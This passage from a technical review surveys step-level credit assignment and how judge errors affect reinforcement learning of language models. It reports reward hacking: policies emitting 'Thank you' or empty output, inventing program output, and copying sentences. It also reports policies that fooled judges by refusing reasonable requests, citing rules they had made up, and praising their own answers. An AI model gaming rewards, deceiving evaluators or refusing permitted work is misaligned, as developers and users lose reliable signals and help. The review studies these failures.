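PURE, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, still sums the scores but first rescales each score rᵢ:

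$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

When T is small, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. The sum is then close to that score for every step up to the lowest-scoring one, and close to zero for the steps after it. Even with T = 1, all nine steps of the recorded solution had negative returns, and the lowest return was at the first wrong step.

The process reward model in the experiments had 7 billion parameters and was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when the policy also received rewards for correct answers. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, well below the policy's starting score. With the minimum score instead, training was stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives the results for the policy Qwen2.5-Math-7B at its best checkpoint.

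| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Correct answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores only, minimum | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

On one benchmark, the policies that used step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. The combined reward was also best for the other two policies in the study. Its large lead here comes almost entirely from AMC23, a competition set on which it scored 82.5%, compared with 60% for each of the other two rewards. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three rewards averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%.

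Using the minimum only delayed reward hacking. In every run with step scores alone, the policy eventually raised its score without solving problems. With the minimum, this happened at training step 270, when the policy learned to output "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without seeing what follows, so it could not detect that no solution would come. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to stop this.

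When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other solutions' average score per step as a baseline, solutions with more steps lost more, and the policy learned to write everything as one step. Using the minimum step score as the reward may also work less well for agents than for mathematics. An agent that picks up the wrong key, goes back and succeeds would still receive the score of its one mistake.

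### Training with a general-purpose judge

PURE needed a specially trained scorer, but *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary language models with 70 or 72 billion parameters as judges. The judge reads a whole solution and lists its wrong steps in a single pass, without estimating the chance of success from each step. To reduce random errors, it does this four times. A step counts as wrong if at least half of the lists include it or, in a stricter version, if all of them do.

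Each token then receives the reward

$$R_t = 2 \cdot [\text{answer correct}] - 1 \cdot [\text{token in a wrong step}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A token in a correct solution gets at least 1 and a token in an incorrect solution at most 0, so the final answer always counts for more than the steps. With a penalty of 2, a wrong step in a correct solution would get 0, the same as a sound step in an incorrect one.

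The table shows average accuracy on three or four mathematics benchmarks, using the better of the two voting rules for each policy.

| Policy | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 12.5% | 13.4% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3, 3B | 18.4% | 21.6% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 29.9% | 28.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 31.3% | 31.2% | 34.8% |

GRPO was a weak baseline for the two Qwen policies, since it did not improve on the supervised fine-tuning they had already gone through. CAPO improved on supervised fine-tuning by 3.5 points with the larger policy and 0.6 with the smaller.

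The 1.5B Qwen policy's average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 30.2% with a penalty of 1, 29.3% with 0.1 and 26.2% with 5. When the penalty was too high, solutions grew longer and the reward per token rose while accuracy fell, because the policy earned reward for long series of simple, correct steps that did not lead to the answer.

A year later, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, reported larger gains on agent tasks. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial decision model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text. For each step, it asks whether the step made progress towards completing the task. The method converts the answer p into a credit and adds it to the advantage:

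$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + w\,\frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the step scores from the eight attempts at the same task, and w is a fixed weight. The floor of 0.1 prevents tiny differences between scores from becoming large credits.

The policy was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld and WebShop tasks it solved. GiGPO and GraphGPO already give credit to individual steps.

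| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate by 23.7 and 29.2 points on ALFWorld and by 13.1 points on WebShop. It added only 2 to 7 points to methods that already assigned credit to individual steps, and on WebShop those differences were too small to rule out chance. The WebShop gain over GRPO may be partly due to familiarity, because most of the test goals in the standard set-up also occur in training. On goals that did not occur in training, DM-PRM raised success by 7.8 points, from 69.2% to 77.0%, in one run of each method.

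A simple rule did not work as a substitute for the model's scores. In one ablation, the rule gave 1 to every step that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one, and 0 to the rest. After 60 rounds of training, the policy solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. It had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without helping with the task. The decision model gave such steps scores close to zero.

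A policy can learn the wrong behavior even from reasonable scores. An untrained agent on WebShop mostly buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored 0.08 on average, while returning to the search page scored 0.47. When DM-PRM compared every step with every other step, the agent learned to buy less often, and its purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 attempts within three rounds of training. Fan, Zheng and colleagues therefore compared purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. They made this choice, and set a lower weight for WebShop, after short pilot runs.

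The decision model's input also includes whether the attempt succeeded, which could cause outcome leakage. ALFWorld scores showed little sign of this early in training. The type of step explained 39% of the variation in scores and the outcome only 7%, and actions that had no effect scored equally low in successes and failures. On WebShop, the prompt includes an instruction to use the outcome, since a successful purchase shows that the agent opened the right product.

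Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 per ALFWorld run. Delay was therefore not a problem here, although it is the reason *AgentTune* advises against calling a hosted judge during GRPO.

### Learning when every attempt fails

Much of DM-PRM's advantage came early in training, when the outcome gives GRPO little to learn from. In the first round, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a 1.5B policy on several long tasks, where 96.5% of attempts failed and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Yet human annotators and a language model found that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts gave useful information, for example because they carried out a necessary operation.

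Transition-wise Rubric Credit Assignment (TRCA) uses this information without calling a judge during training. Before training, a language model writes a list of conditions for each type of task. Each condition describes useful information the agent might find, an operation it must complete, or an invalid action. The training program then checks each transition against the list.

The reward has two parts. The first adds reward every time a transition meets a useful condition and subtracts reward for invalid actions. The second adds reward only the first time a transition meets a condition. In the puzzle, an agent that kept dropping the key and picking it up again could collect the repeated reward many times but the first-time reward only once. The relative weight of the two parts therefore determines how much reward the agent can get by repeating itself.

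With a 7B policy, TRCA scored 6.0% to 12.6% higher on WebShop than the other methods in the study. Other methods did better on some tasks, such as ALFWorld's cleaning tasks, where the 1.5B policy reached 97.6% with HCAPO and 92.5% with TRCA.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a process reward model's step scores only when every solution in a group is wrong. If some solutions to a mathematics problem are correct and others wrong, it uses plain GRPO. Groups with no correct solution are common. Before training, the 1.5B policy failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one training set and 82.9% in a harder one.

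The ablations separate the effect of the gate from that of the step credit. The table shows the 1.5B policy's average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores, as one reward for the whole solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Compared with plain GRPO, which reached 24.8%, both kinds of process reward hurt performance when they replaced the answer check and helped when they only filled in for it. With the gate in place, crediting individual steps instead of whole solutions added only 1.1 points. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that uses no process rewards, reached 26.6%.

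The study reports gains over GRPO of about 20% for the 1.5B policy and 12% for the 7B one. These are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark, and they give a lot of weight to small tests. For the 7B policy, the largest relative gain, nearly 50%, came from solving one more of 30 competition problems. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points for the 1.5B policy and 1.6 for the 7B one.

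The policy trained on the product of step scores had learned to write solutions that scored well with the process reward model used in training. On a set of hard problems, its solutions received an average score of 0.51 from that model and 0.03 from an independent one. VeriGate's solutions received 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies solved less than 2% of these problems.

For each step, VeriGate sums the scores from that step to the end, the same form that made training collapse in *Stop Summation*. It then subtracts the group's average sum and divides by the standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum doesn't change the advantages, but the proof doesn't cover adding the same amount to every step's score, which raises the sums of early steps more. Suppose one failed solution has three steps, another has six, and every step scores 0.5.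 The sums average 1.0 in the short solution and 1.75 in the long one, so the update favors the long solution although its steps are no better. The gate limits this bias to groups in which every attempt failed. In the experiments, summing still beat using each step's score alone by 2.5 points.

### Checking the judge against results

A training method can also use the judge only to decide where to look. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called ProVer. The judge compares a successful attempt with failed ones at the same task and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference. The training program returns the environment to its state just before the segment and lets the current policy finish the task eight times. It does the same from just after the segment.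 The credit is the difference in success rates:

$$\hat\Delta = \hat V_{\text{after}} - \hat V_{\text{before}}$$

If the policy succeeds in 3 of 8 continuations from before the segment and 7 of 8 from after it, every token in the segment gets an extra 0.5. If the success rate does not rise, the segment gets nothing extra. The change in success rate measures the segment's advantage under the current policy, including how well that policy recovers from mistakes, which a transcript does not show.

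The table gives the average score over ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. CriticSearch turns a judge's verdict on each action directly into credit. Here, its judge uses the same language model as ProVer's.

| Method | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| CriticSearch | 54.3 | 62.3 |
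| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

ProVer outperforms GRPO by 5.4 and 4.3 points, or 9.91% and 7.12% in relative terms. The extra attempts alone did not help, so the gain came from where ProVer used them. The gain also depended on the judge's choice of segments. With randomly chosen segments and the rest of the method unchanged, the 4B policy averaged 59.7, slightly below GRPO. On the search questions, 62.5% of the judge's segments had a positive measured effect, compared with 19.5% of the random ones.

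The more capable judge, GPT-5.4, produced worse policies than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in all three environments. A judge that only proposes segments may not need to be very capable, since the continuations correct many of its errors. But Jung and colleagues report variation over three evaluation runs, which may not reflect how much results would vary if they repeated the training.

The check can also be wrong, because it uses only eight continuations. If a segment made no difference and the policy succeeded half the time whether it started before or after the segment, the measured effect would still be positive in about 40% of cases. ProVer keeps the positive results and discards the negative ones, so such segments would receive an average bonus of about 0.1. The method also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulated store but not on a live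 website.

*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCALE, a method that reduces step credit instead of checking it. SCALE trains a critic network, rather than prompting a judge, to predict from the record so far whether the attempt will succeed. It credits each action with the changes in that prediction, multiplies this credit by a reliability weight between 0 and 1, and adds the result to PPO's usual advantage.

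The weight is the product of two measures of how well the critic's predictions match the results. The first is one minus the ratio of the critic's mean squared error to that of a predictor that always gives the average success rate. The second is the share of the variation in results that the predictions explain. If half of all attempts succeed, the constant predictor has a mean squared error of 0.25. A critic with an error of 0.15 then gets 1 − 0.15/0.25, or 0.4, on the first measure. If its errors average zero, it also gets 0.4 on the second, so the weight is 0.16.

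SCALE did better than the methods it was compared with in most tests, by up to 4.1 points. However, it gives every step in a round of training the same reliability weight, so it cannot discount early steps more than late ones, even though a critic's reliability varies between steps. When Liu and colleagues tested PPO's ordinary critic on pairs of alternative actions, it ranked those near the end of an attempt fairly well but did little better than chance on those far from the end.

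### Lucky actions

Step credit can also be unreliable when no model scores the steps. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found this in GiGPO, which compares the results of actions taken from the same state. In one example, six of the seven attempts that took action A from a certain state succeeded, as did the only attempt that took action B. GiGPO favors B because its observed success rate is 100%, compared with 86% for A, even though B's rate comes from a single attempt.

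If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, with no discounting, each success gets a credit of +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Action B therefore gets +0.38, while action A averages −0.05. As the policy settled on its preferred actions, there were more states where it tried some actions repeatedly and others perhaps only once. These states rose from 9% to 28% of those GiGPO compared.

The remedy, evidence-calibrated policy optimization (ECPO), pulls the average for each action towards the average for the state, most strongly when there are few attempts:

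$$\tilde\mu_a = \frac{n_a \bar G_a + \kappa\,\mu}{n_a+\kappa}$$

Here n_a is the number of times the policy tried action *a*, G̅_a is the average return after it, μ is the average return for the state, and κ sets how strongly each estimate is pulled toward μ. With κ = 2, the estimate for B falls from 1.00 to 0.92 and the estimate for A rises from 0.857 to 0.861.

In this example, the pull alone has little effect, because ECPO then divides by the spread of the adjusted averages, which has also shrunk. A second weight protects the policy. This weight is the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains. Here that share is only 2%, since most of the variation comes from A sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. ECPO therefore removes at least 98% of the step credit at this state and relies on the outcome of the whole attempt.

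With a 1.5B policy, ECPO improved on GiGPO by 5.2 points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop. With a 7B policy, the gains were 1.1 and 2.3 points. The same correction could apply to a judge's scores, which are also noisy when few attempts take an action, but Li and colleagues tested it only on credit calculated from outcomes.

### What the comparisons leave open

Most of the policies in these studies have between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Several methods, including VeriGate and ECPO, produced smaller gains with larger policies, although CAPO's gain was largest with its biggest policy. None of the results shows what step scores would add to the training of a frontier model, which fails less often on tasks like these and may have more relevant knowledge than the judge.

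The agent studies also share a narrow set of tests. DM-PRM, TRCA, ProVer, SCALE and ECPO all use ALFWorld and WebShop, and the best policies now solve well over 90% of the ALFWorld tasks. The researchers who proposed each method also ran the comparison and chose its settings.

The results for plain GRPO also differ between these studies, as they did between the HCAPO and RELACE studies. With the same 1.5B Qwen2.5 policy, GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld is 66.3% in the DM-PRM study and 72.8% in the SCALE study. This difference is larger than many of the gains over competing methods, so ranking methods by results from separate studies would be unreliable.

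It is also unclear how much the judge's accuracy matters once the judge is good enough to be useful. Fan, Zheng and colleagues found that scoring with Claude Sonnet 5 cost tens to hundreds of times as much as scoring with their decision model, but they did not train a policy on Claude's scores to see whether it would learn more.

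## How do errors in the judge become errors in the policy?

How a judge's mistakes affect training depends less on how many there are than on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a judge scores customer-support agents. Its error is random if it misjudges one attempt in ten regardless of what the agent wrote, and systematic if it tends to reject correct replies that contain a table. If it accepts any reply that mentions an eligibility check, the policy can earn reward by mentioning checks it never made, and training then makes the judge's mistake more frequent.

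*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors by their rates. Random errors occur at constant rates during training, while the rates of systematic errors can change because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid them.

### Random errors

For a yes-or-no reward, two rates describe a random error. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right attempts that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong ones. A right attempt earns 1 with probability TPR and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is TPR. In the same way, a wrong attempt's expected reward is FPR. The expected gap between them is

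$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{wrong}] = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = J$$

J is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong attempts equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong attempts more often than right ones.

The table shows the average advantages that GRPO's formula then gives in a large group in which half of the attempts are right.

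| TPR | FPR | J | Average advantage, right attempts | Average advantage, wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

If the judge accepts 80% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones, the policy learns in the right direction but at half the speed it would with a perfect judge. If the judge accepts 40% of correct attempts and 50% of wrong ones, each update makes wrong attempts slightly more likely, so more training makes the policy worse.

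Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how this plays out over a whole training run. If p is the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, then in the simplest case

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here ṗ is the rate at which p changes, η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so p falls towards 0 if J is positive and rises towards 1 if J is negative. Random errors therefore change the speed of learning but not its outcome, as long as J stays above zero.

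Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. This holds at first, but the delay grows as wrong answers become rarer. If half the answers are wrong at the start, the equation implies that training with a judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones (J = 0.5) takes about 2.3 times as many steps as training with a perfect judge to bring wrong answers down to 10%, and about 4.6 times as many to reach 1%. With a perfect judge, the rewards hardly vary once nearly all answers are right, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the effect of the few remaining mistakes. A judge that rejects a fifth of the right answers keeps the rewards varying, which removes this magnification.

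The proof assumes that the judge gives one yes-or-no score per answer, with one error rate for all right answers and one for all wrong answers. It also assumes that updates are small, and the equation describes their average effect. The policy must sometimes answer correctly at the start, since training cannot reinforce an answer that never occurs. The analysis treats each prompt separately, so it assumes that learning from one question does not affect the policy's answers to another.

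To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems and flipped the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Each row is the average of five runs.

| J | FPR | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
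| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The last row has the same J as the judge with rates of 0.4 and 0.5, and the policy lost almost all of its ability. Some of this loss may have come from the length limit, because answers that exceeded it received no reward even if they would have been right. The experiment lasted only two passes through the problems, so it does not show that policies with noisy rewards would eventually catch up.

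Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that moderate noise caused small losses in a larger model, Qwen3 8B. They randomly selected groups of attempts at the same problem and inverted every test result in each selected group. If each group is inverted with probability p, the average advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2p, which is also the value of J. Up to p = 0.2, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 0.890 reached with correct results, though the confidence interval at 0.2 allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. The score fell by 2 points at p = 0.3 and substantially at 0.4, where J is still positive.

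The same study replaced the test runner with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. In single runs, the policy's score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with correct test results. The judges differed in both the number and the pattern of their errors, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered more.

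### Errors the policy learns to seek

J can change sign during training if the policy influences the judge's errors. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers, and every wrong answer that cites an invented source. If 5% of wrong answers cite one at first, the false-positive rate is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, and J is 0.8 − 0.145 = 0.655. But a wrong answer with an invented source earns a reward of 1, while a right answer earns 0.8 on average, so training favors inventing sources. Once 90% of wrong answers cite an invented source, the false-positive rate is 0.91 and J is −0.11.

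Egashira and colleagues planted errors of this kind in an exact checker for decimal arithmetic and trained two small models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid the format and ended up about as accurate as models trained with the exact checker. False positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, almost every answer earned reward by about step 50, and the models' improvement stalled.

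In two other versions, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, so accuracy rose and then leveled off. When it was "python", they wrote something resembling a program and invented its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The damage depended on what else the models did when they used the word. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the damage, since training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first.

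Some errors described earlier fit this pattern, such as judges' bias towards positive labels and summed scores that favor long trajectories. Generated reward code that gives the same bonus repeatedly has a similar effect.

A policy will learn to exploit a judge's error only if doing so brings more reward than honest work. In a pilot for *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026), the researchers stored reference answers in databases that a model was learning to query. They first taught the model to read these answers, which it did in 16.9% of test samples. The reward function often accepted this shortcut, but gave it 0.65 on average, compared with 0.88 for other attempts. After training with this reward, the model took the shortcut in only 2.1% of samples. This was a single run, and the shortcut might have persisted on questions the model could not answer honestly.

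### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes an early argument about how a judge's errors affect the policy. It studied agents in three difficult games: Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft; Montezuma's Revenge; and a grid world with long sequences of instructions. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, converted the agent's behavior and a written instruction into two lists of numbers, and the agent received a higher reward when the lists were more similar.

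Agents trained on these rewards often did worse than agents with a novelty bonus, which rewards them for reaching unfamiliar situations and ignores the instructions. To find out why, Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of behavior and instructions and altered one side of each pair by reversing the behavior, negating the instruction, cutting off half of a two-part task or swapping the order of its parts. The altered pairs no longer matched, but the models still gave them high scores. Such a model could reward an agent for servicing a machine and then switching it off, even though the instruction was to switch it off first. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents repeated the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in a certain direction.

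The researchers then used simulated rewards to separate the two kinds of error. False positives lowered the agents' final score more than false negatives did. In their theoretical argument, they treat the reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. An agent that receives credit for a subtask it has not completed must still complete it, so the reward overestimates how close the agent is. Overestimates raise an upper bound on how far the policy can fall short of the best one, while underestimates leave the bound unchanged. A higher bound allows a worse result but does not prove that one will occur.

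Later studies support this conclusion for errors a policy can exploit, but not for every false positive. In an experiment by Rad and colleagues with J fixed at 0.3, the policy solved 14.6% of problems when the judge made only false positives and 16.0% when it made only false negatives. GRPO may explain some of this difference. The policy was usually wrong, so a judge without false positives gave few rewards. The rewards therefore had a small standard deviation, and GRPO divides by it, which made each reward count for more.

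Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that, for the same amount of ranking error, rewards that were too high on average did more damage than rewards that were too low. But they cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school mathematics in which random false negatives did more harm than random false positives. False positives are dangerous mainly because a policy can learn to trigger them, which it cannot do when they are random.

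### Blind spots that spread

False negatives can also do serious damage if they are concentrated on one kind of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so the policy should answer only when it is more likely than not to be right.

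At its default setting, the main judge accepted too many wrong answers to teach this, so the researchers raised the probability of correctness it required until it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. It then required a probability of more than 98%, and rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer only 96%.

Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of questions about the 187 other former-state capitals it had known. It still gave the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten them.

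To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the unseen capitals when all 12 answers were accepted, 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all were rejected. The policy also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than its judge did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, while the policy trained on its verdicts refused 89% and 5%, respectively.

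*Rate or Fate?* cannot predict this loss because it treats each prompt separately. A neural network generalizes from one question to similar ones, so a bias against a category can spread to questions the judge never scored.

The policy memorized the individual wrong answers that the judge rewarded, but these errors mostly did not carry over to new questions. A judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, and only 3 points more often on new ones. Errors in judging the form of an answer affected new questions too, because form does not depend on the question. In all eight runs, training with a grader that favored long answers made the policy's answers to new questions longer.

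### Training against language model judges

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers often measure a judge's errors against a stronger judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the stronger judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, some with written reasoning and some without, then used these models as judges in policy training.

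After this preparation, the two types of judge agreed with the reference judge about equally well on a fixed set of answers, but they had very different effects on the policies. With judges that did not reason, the training score kept rising while the reference judge's score began to fall. With reasoning judges, the policies scored very highly with the reference judge as well as in training.

Much of that success came from deception. The policies refused reasonable requests, justified the refusals with rules they had made up, and praised their own responses. This worked even though Liu and colleagues had written safeguards against manipulative answers into the judges' instructions. It also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a creative writing test where a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. A high score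 from a second language model is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved.

The reward can also be accurate about each sentence but miss what makes an answer useful. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examines systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The reward is the share of sentences that the documents support, and a copied sentence is always easy to support, so policies learned to copy sentences instead of writing an answer. All of the standard training methods raised the reward, but two language model judges that compared whole answers did not prefer the answers from any of these methods to those from the untrained model. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), another reward rose when the policy added claims that were supported but irrelevant.

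### Stricter thresholds

Raising the threshold for reward lowers both the false-positive rate and the true-positive rate, so J can rise or fall. The table shows results from Yue and Vance for one set of questions. The true score is 100 if every answer is right, and "I don't know" counts as 50.

| Reward during training | True score, Qwen | True score, Llama | Known former-state capitals refused, Qwen / Llama |
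|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – |
| Judge, default threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% / 0% |
| Judge, accepts 50% of answers | 70.4 | 74.3 | 15% / 88% |
| Judge, accepts 35% of answers | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% / 98% |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% / 2% |

The middle threshold helped Qwen, which knew fewer answers, and hurt Llama. The 70.4 figure excludes one of the six runs, in which Qwen refused every question. Choosing a threshold at which the judge accepted answers as often as the answer key did could also do harm. With two of the four judges tested at that threshold, Llama still learned to refuse about 40% of the questions about capitals of former states that it knew the answers to.

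### Several judges

A majority vote reduces errors that the judges make independently. Suppose three judges each have a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.3. If their errors are independent, the majority accepts 89.6% of right attempts and 21.6% of wrong ones, so J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, rises from 0.5 to 0.68. If all three always make the same errors, J stays at 0.5.

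Real judges often make the same errors. In Yue and Vance's study, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 critical training answers, and the trained policies refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the deceptive writing also worked on judges not used in training.

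### Audits against the truth

An audit compares the judge's verdicts with reliable labels, so it can reveal errors that several judges share. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether an audit before training predicts the harm to the policy. They trained policies with about 4 billion parameters to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, and a program calculates exactly which of them determined the decision. The researchers could therefore score every explanation correctly even when the training reward was flawed.

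Each reward's selection error was measured before training. This is how often the reward gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with a tie counting as half an error. The policy's true score was 0.731 at the start.

| Reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Random errors in 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
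| Pays for naming the decisive features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Pays if the named features are enough to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Pays for stating the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Two of these rewards do not penalize irrelevant features, so the policy learned to name more features, in one case eight when only three mattered. The last reward ranks explanations no better than chance, but it did less damage than we would expect from its selection error, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision and earned the same reward. As a result, the policy learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps.

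Damage therefore depended on the selection error, the share of steps that provided a learning signal, and whether the reward was too generous. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other models and software, the reward for sufficient features did harm in all 10 runs, but much less than in the original experiment. The audit can therefore be used to identify a problem, but not to predict how much harm it will do.

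In another test, Claude Haiku served as the judge and identified the features named in each explanation. It had a selection error of 0.090 and tended to score slightly too low. The policy trained with this judge reached 0.865, about the same as with exact rewards. This was a single run, but it shows that a language model judge can be accurate enough in a narrow role.

An audit needs enough labeled attempts to distinguish a useful judge from a harmful one. Suppose it has 100 right and 100 wrong attempts. If the judge accepts 80% of the right attempts and 30% of the wrong ones, the 95% interval for the difference between these rates is about 0.38 to 0.62, which is above zero. If it accepts 40% and 50%, the interval is about −0.24 to 0.04, which does not rule out a useful judge. Showing that this second judge is harmful would take about 190 attempts of each kind.

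The labels also have to come from fresh attempts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's prompt until it agreed with people on 80% of cases in a small set, but agreement on the full set was only 51.9%. The problem is worse during training because the policy changes what the judge has to evaluate. Yue and Vance recommend counting rejections separately for each kind of question, both before and after training. Overall, policies trained with their strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections, so the lost category did not show up in the averages.

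### Early stopping and staying close to the original model

Stopping training early can help when a policy's true performance rises and then falls, as happened with the judges that did not reason. The judge's score cannot show when to stop, because it keeps rising. Developers need regular audits to find the peak, and those audits must measure whatever is getting worse. Average accuracy, for example, would not have revealed the lost capitals. Stopping early does not help a policy that has leveled off too soon.

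Performance can fall even when the reward contains no errors. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with error-free test results, its validation score dropped from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505.

Another common precaution is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from the original model's. Rad and colleagues show that this penalty prevents complete collapse when J is negative, but the policy still ends up worse than it started. The penalty also limits useful learning. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), strengthening it reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, a KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and emptier. Directly penalizing copying made the model decline most questions.

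### Changing the judge

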